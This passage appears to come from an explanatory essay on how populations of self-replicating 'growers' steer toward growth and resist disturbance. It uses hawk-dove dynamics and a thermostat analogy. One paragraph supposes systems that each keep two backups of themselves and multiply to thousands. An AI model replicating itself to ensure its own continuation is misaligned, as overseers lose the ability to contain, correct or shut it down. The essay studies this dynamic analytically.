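Removing half the growers delays them by only about 14 periods, the time they take to double. If new growers can arise by accident, removing all of them also causes only a delay, so a population with no growers is inside the basin too. The population therefore meets the definition and is robust to some very large disturbances. It also fits Critch's description, because it doesn't matter which of the ten growers survive.

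The population is much less robust to a small disturbance that continues. If someone removes 5 per cent of the growers every period, their number changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each period, so they slowly decline. A thermostat copes better because it runs the boiler for longer if a window stays open. The growers don't multiply faster when someone keeps removing them. If they could, the removals would have to increase too to keep them declining.

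Such a broad definition is easy to meet, and a competing population does not always steer towards growth. In the full world of 1,000 places where nothing fails and every holder can defend its place, ten growers stay at ten indefinitely. The hawk-dove population with V = 2 and C = 6 steers towards a mixture of one-third hawks, although no animal has that proportion as its target.

A population can also steer towards growth when none of its members has growth as a target. Suppose a system tries to keep two working backups of itself, and each backup follows the same rule. The first system makes two backups, those two make four more, and after ten rounds there are 2,047 systems, each with a target as modest as a thermostat's. Someone who examined only one system might expect growth to stop at three, unless they noticed that the backups also make backups.

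The rule each system follows is still a necessary cause of the growth. If every backup counted the original and the other backup as its own two spares, each family would stop at three systems, however favourable the environment was. But this would stop the growth only if every family adopted the new rule. If one family in ten kept the old rule, it would still double about once a round and soon outnumber all the others.
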